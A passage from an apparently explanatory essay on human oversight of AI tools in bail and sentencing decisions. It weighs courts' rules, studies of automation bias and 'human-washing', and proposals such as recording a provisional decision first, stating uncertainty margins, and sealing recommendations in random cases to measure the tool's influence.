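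| UNESCO guidelines | Nothing with legal force | Nothing with legal force; they recommend oversight and auditability | Whatever national law doesn't settle |
| China | AI rulings in place of a judge's | The judge to take responsibility | Whether to use the tool, and how much weight to give it |
| Kerala | Using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments | Approved tools, human checks and a record of each use | Whether to use AI for the permitted tasks |
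| England and Wales | Putting confidential information into a public chatbot | Checks on accuracy, and personal responsibility | Whether to use AI, and usually whether to mention it |

Suppose Marsh's judge signs a chatbot's draft that sentences him to three years. In Kerala she has broken the rules by letting the draft determine the sentence. In China she might reply that the draft was only a reference and that she takes responsibility for it. In England she has ignored advice, but Marsh's lawyer may never find out, because the judgment doesn't have to mention the chatbot. There is a respectable reason for not requiring this disclosure, since judges have never had to list the conversations and books that helped them decide.

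Kerala's requirement to record each use of AI is the most useful of these requirements, because someone can inspect the record afterwards. But it works only if judges use the approved tools. If a judge consults a chatbot on her own phone, the court's log won't show it.

### Does a human reviewer control the tool?

The strongest criticism of these policies comes from Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen found that lay people use risk scores poorly. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that people generally can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Even so, he found, the policies make a flawed tool look acceptable, so agencies adopt it with a false sense of security and can blame the human reviewer when it fails.

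The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that simply adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

Green's main point is that people are bad at finding a tool's mistakes. Judges often override their tools, as they did in Dane County, Kentucky and Virginia, but in the study of a mid-Atlantic city, most judges predicted less well than the algorithm when they departed from it.

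The arithmetic is unforgiving. If each recommendation is either right or wrong, then overriding a wrong one removes an error and overriding a right one adds an error:

change in errors = right recommendations overridden − wrong recommendations overridden

Suppose 20 recommendations in 100 are wrong and the judge overrides 30 of the 100 at random. She will correct about six errors and introduce about 24, raising the total from 20 to about 38. To reduce the total, more than half of her overrides must be of wrong recommendations. A busy judge with few facts beyond those used in the score will struggle to do that.

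This calculation assumes that everyone agrees on which recommendations are right. A judge who overrides a recommendation because she considers the county's framework too strict isn't making a mistake by her own standard, and in an important sense she has kept control of the decision. The reply to Green is therefore strongest where judges disagree with a policy and weakest where the tool makes a factual or statistical error that only careful checking would reveal.

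Evidence from medicine supports Green on errors of that second kind. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. All of them were free to reject the suggestions. When the suggestion was right, all the groups chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent. Reading a mammogram differs from deciding bail, and no lawyer was there to challenge the suggestions, but the study shows that professional training and a power to override may not be enough to prevent such errors.

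Courts could run a similar test in training sessions, using mock files that contain planted errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the judge's screen has an override button, but only a test like the mammography study can show whether judges press it at the right time.

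Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce empirical evidence that its form of oversight works, and then obtain approval through a democratic public review. Under this proposal, Marsh's county would have had to test its judges' oversight before buying the tool. But the institution approves a tool only in general, and voters may approve a harsh one. Nobody on a review board will know that Marsh was in surgery on the day of his hearing, so his case still needs a judge who looks at the hospital record.

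### A fair-looking procedure can be an empty one

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) shows why it would be a mistake for courts to evaluate oversight by asking the public whether the procedure seems fair. (Benjamin Chen, a law professor in Hong Kong, is not the Chen who wrote with Green.) In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

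In an experiment, people considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the difference disappeared when a human kept the final say, even with minimal scrutiny. The researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB about a talk by one of them.

If a thorough review and a brief one get about the same fairness rating, a court can't use the rating to tell which of the two its judges are doing. Suppose one county gives its judge 20 minutes to read Marsh's file and a neighbouring county gives its judge 20 seconds to approve the recommendation. Survey respondents may rate both procedures equally fair, and an official who relied on those ratings would see no reason to pay for the extra time. Nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate, a risk that Chen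 and colleagues call "human-washing" and that is close to what Green predicted.

The human reviewer removed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The published summary doesn't explain the difference, but people who already distrust the courts may be less reassured by a judge's presence.

Perceived fairness still matters because people may be more willing to accept an unwelcome decision if they think the court treated them fairly. But the participants were rating the fairness of someone else's case from a description. Marsh would know whether the judge had asked him about the hospital, and he might give a very different rating.

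### Deciding before seeing the output

A court could require the judge to record a provisional decision before the software shows her its recommendation. She could still change her mind, but she would already have formed her own view, and the court would have a record of any change. If AI drafts the sentencing decision, she would enter the term and her two main reasons before opening the draft.

Experiments in which lay people made their own prediction before seeing a risk score had mixed results. Predicting first improved accuracy in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment but not in Fogliato and colleagues', where it also left people's final predictions slightly closer to the score. Predicting first therefore doesn't reliably make people more independent of the score.

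The 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022), another study led by Fogliato, behaved differently when they read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right, seemingly because they had already committed to an answer. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

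That is a drawback if the tool is more accurate than the judge. It matters less here, because the aim is to keep the decision with her, and the law assigns it to her. A judge who becomes attached to a hasty first answer is still a problem for Marsh, especially if she records "detain" before his lawyer has spoken. She should therefore record her provisional decision after the lawyers' arguments and before she sees the score.

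*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them decide first and making them wait for the advice. The 199 online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. They followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Judges who are allowed to choose the design they like best may therefore choose the one that protects them least from wrong advice.

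Recording a provisional decision first may add little time. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they had to answer first. If it took a judge 30 seconds, a list of 30 bail hearings would take 15 minutes longer. The greater danger is that she enters "release" every time just to get past the screen. The court could detect that from the records, because her first answers would hardly vary while her final ones would.

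### Giving reasons for following the tool

Many bail systems ask judges to explain themselves only when they depart from a recommendation. Kentucky's did, and New Jersey's bail law requires the explanation in writing. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that Chinese judges had to do the same when they rejected an AI system's recommendation. (The Supreme People's Court issued its opinion allowing them to stop using the tools later that year.)

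A rule that requires written reasons only when a judge overrides a recommendation makes agreement the easier choice. Suppose a reason takes one minute to write and the judge would override 9 of the 30 recommendations she sees in a day. She can save nine minutes by agreeing with all of them. If she has to give a reason in every case, she spends 30 minutes whichever way she decides, so she has no such incentive. That is 21 minutes a day more than the nine she would spend explaining only her overrides, which is a lot when each hearing lasts only a few minutes.

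Some experimental evidence supports making people answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people working with an automated aid made fewer errors from over-relying on it when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The study was a simulation done long before generative AI, and it tested accountability in general. No court appears to have published a test comparing reasons given only for departures with reasons given in every case.

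Giving reasons can also become a formality. A judge can write "I have considered the PSA and the arguments" on every order, and a language model can write something much more impressive. This may satisfy the public. *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2026) reports that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer, but, as with the human reviewer, that impression doesn't show that anyone has controlled the tool.

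A more demanding rule would require the judge to state the best argument against the tool's recommendation and answer it. If she detains Marsh, she would have to write something like, "He was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing, but I am detaining him because…" That sentence takes no longer to write than a stock phrase, and she can't complete it properly without having looked at the evidence. An appeal court could also see at once if she had left out the hospital record.

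### Showing the judge how uncertain the tool is

A score of 4 out of 6 looks equally firm whether it rests on ten thousand cases or on forty. The tool could instead show how many people with that score failed, with a margin of error for the figure. For a failure rate p among n people, a rough 95 per cent margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 30 per cent of 400 local people with Marsh's score missed court, the plausible range for the group's true rate is about 25.5 to 34.5 per cent. This range does not measure Marsh's own risk. With the same rate among only 40 people, the range is about 16 to 44 per cent, and the judge would have good reason to give more weight to what she has heard in court.

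This design did not make lay people's decisions more accurate in an experiment reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). Participants saw how confident an AI system was in each prediction about a person's income. They sensibly relied on the system more when its confidence was high, but to improve their accuracy they also needed knowledge the system lacked, which they could use when its confidence was low. A judge often has such knowledge from the lawyers, so the design may work better in court than it did in the experiment. The general warnings about COMPAS did not change lay people's bail decisions, which suggests that a warning has to be about the specific case.

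A related idea is to show people how the tool might be biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this by having participants make parole decisions without help, with an AI system, and with an AI system plus an explanation of its fairness, in varying order. It reports that the explanations improved fairness. However, participants who worked under all three conditions could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and a judge who has used a tool for years may be less attentive.

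Once someone has worked out the figures, this takes the judge a few seconds per case. It is harder to do with a language model, because there is no equivalent of a group of 400 past defendants. If the model writes "I am fairly confident" in its draft, that phrase does not report a measured error rate.

### Withholding the tool in random cases

This design measures the tool's influence, which the other designs try to limit. A court would routinely seal the recommendation in a random share of hearings until the judge has decided, as the Dane County researchers did in their trial.

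A court wouldn't need to withhold the tool from half its defendants. If a and b are the shares of matching decisions with and without the tool, in n₁ and n₀ cases, then:

influence = a − b

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n₁ + b × (1 − b) ÷ n₀)

In Dane County, with about 950 hearings in each group, the standard error was 2.0 percentage points. If a county with 5,000 hearings a year sealed one recommendation in ten, judges would still have the tool in 4,500 hearings and go without it in 500. With similar rates of agreement, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, so the county could measure an effect of Dane County's size almost as precisely every year.

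With this measurement, the county could detect only year-to-year changes of about six points or more. For a single judge with 500 hearings, 50 of them sealed, the standard error would be nearly seven points, which is too large to show whether she relies on the tool. Measuring influence also doesn't show whether it was undue, so the court should read a sample of the cases in which the tool seems to have influenced the decision.

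The same method could measure the effect of AI-written drafts. The software would draft a decision for every case, but in some cases the judge would write her own decision before anyone read the draft. If sentences were closer to the software's proposed sentence when judges had read the draft first, the difference would show how much the draft had influenced them. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan did not include this comparison.

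Sealing adds almost nothing to the length of a hearing and mainly requires staff time to run the comparison. The Dane County trial found no significant improvement in decisions from the tool, so the usual objection, that sealing treats defendants unequally, is weaker than it would be if courts knew the tool helped. A court can also protect the people in the sealed group. After the judge has recorded her decision to detain Marsh, the clerk opens the recommendation and gives it to both lawyers. If it favours release, his lawyer can ask her to reconsider the same day, and the researchers still have her original decision.
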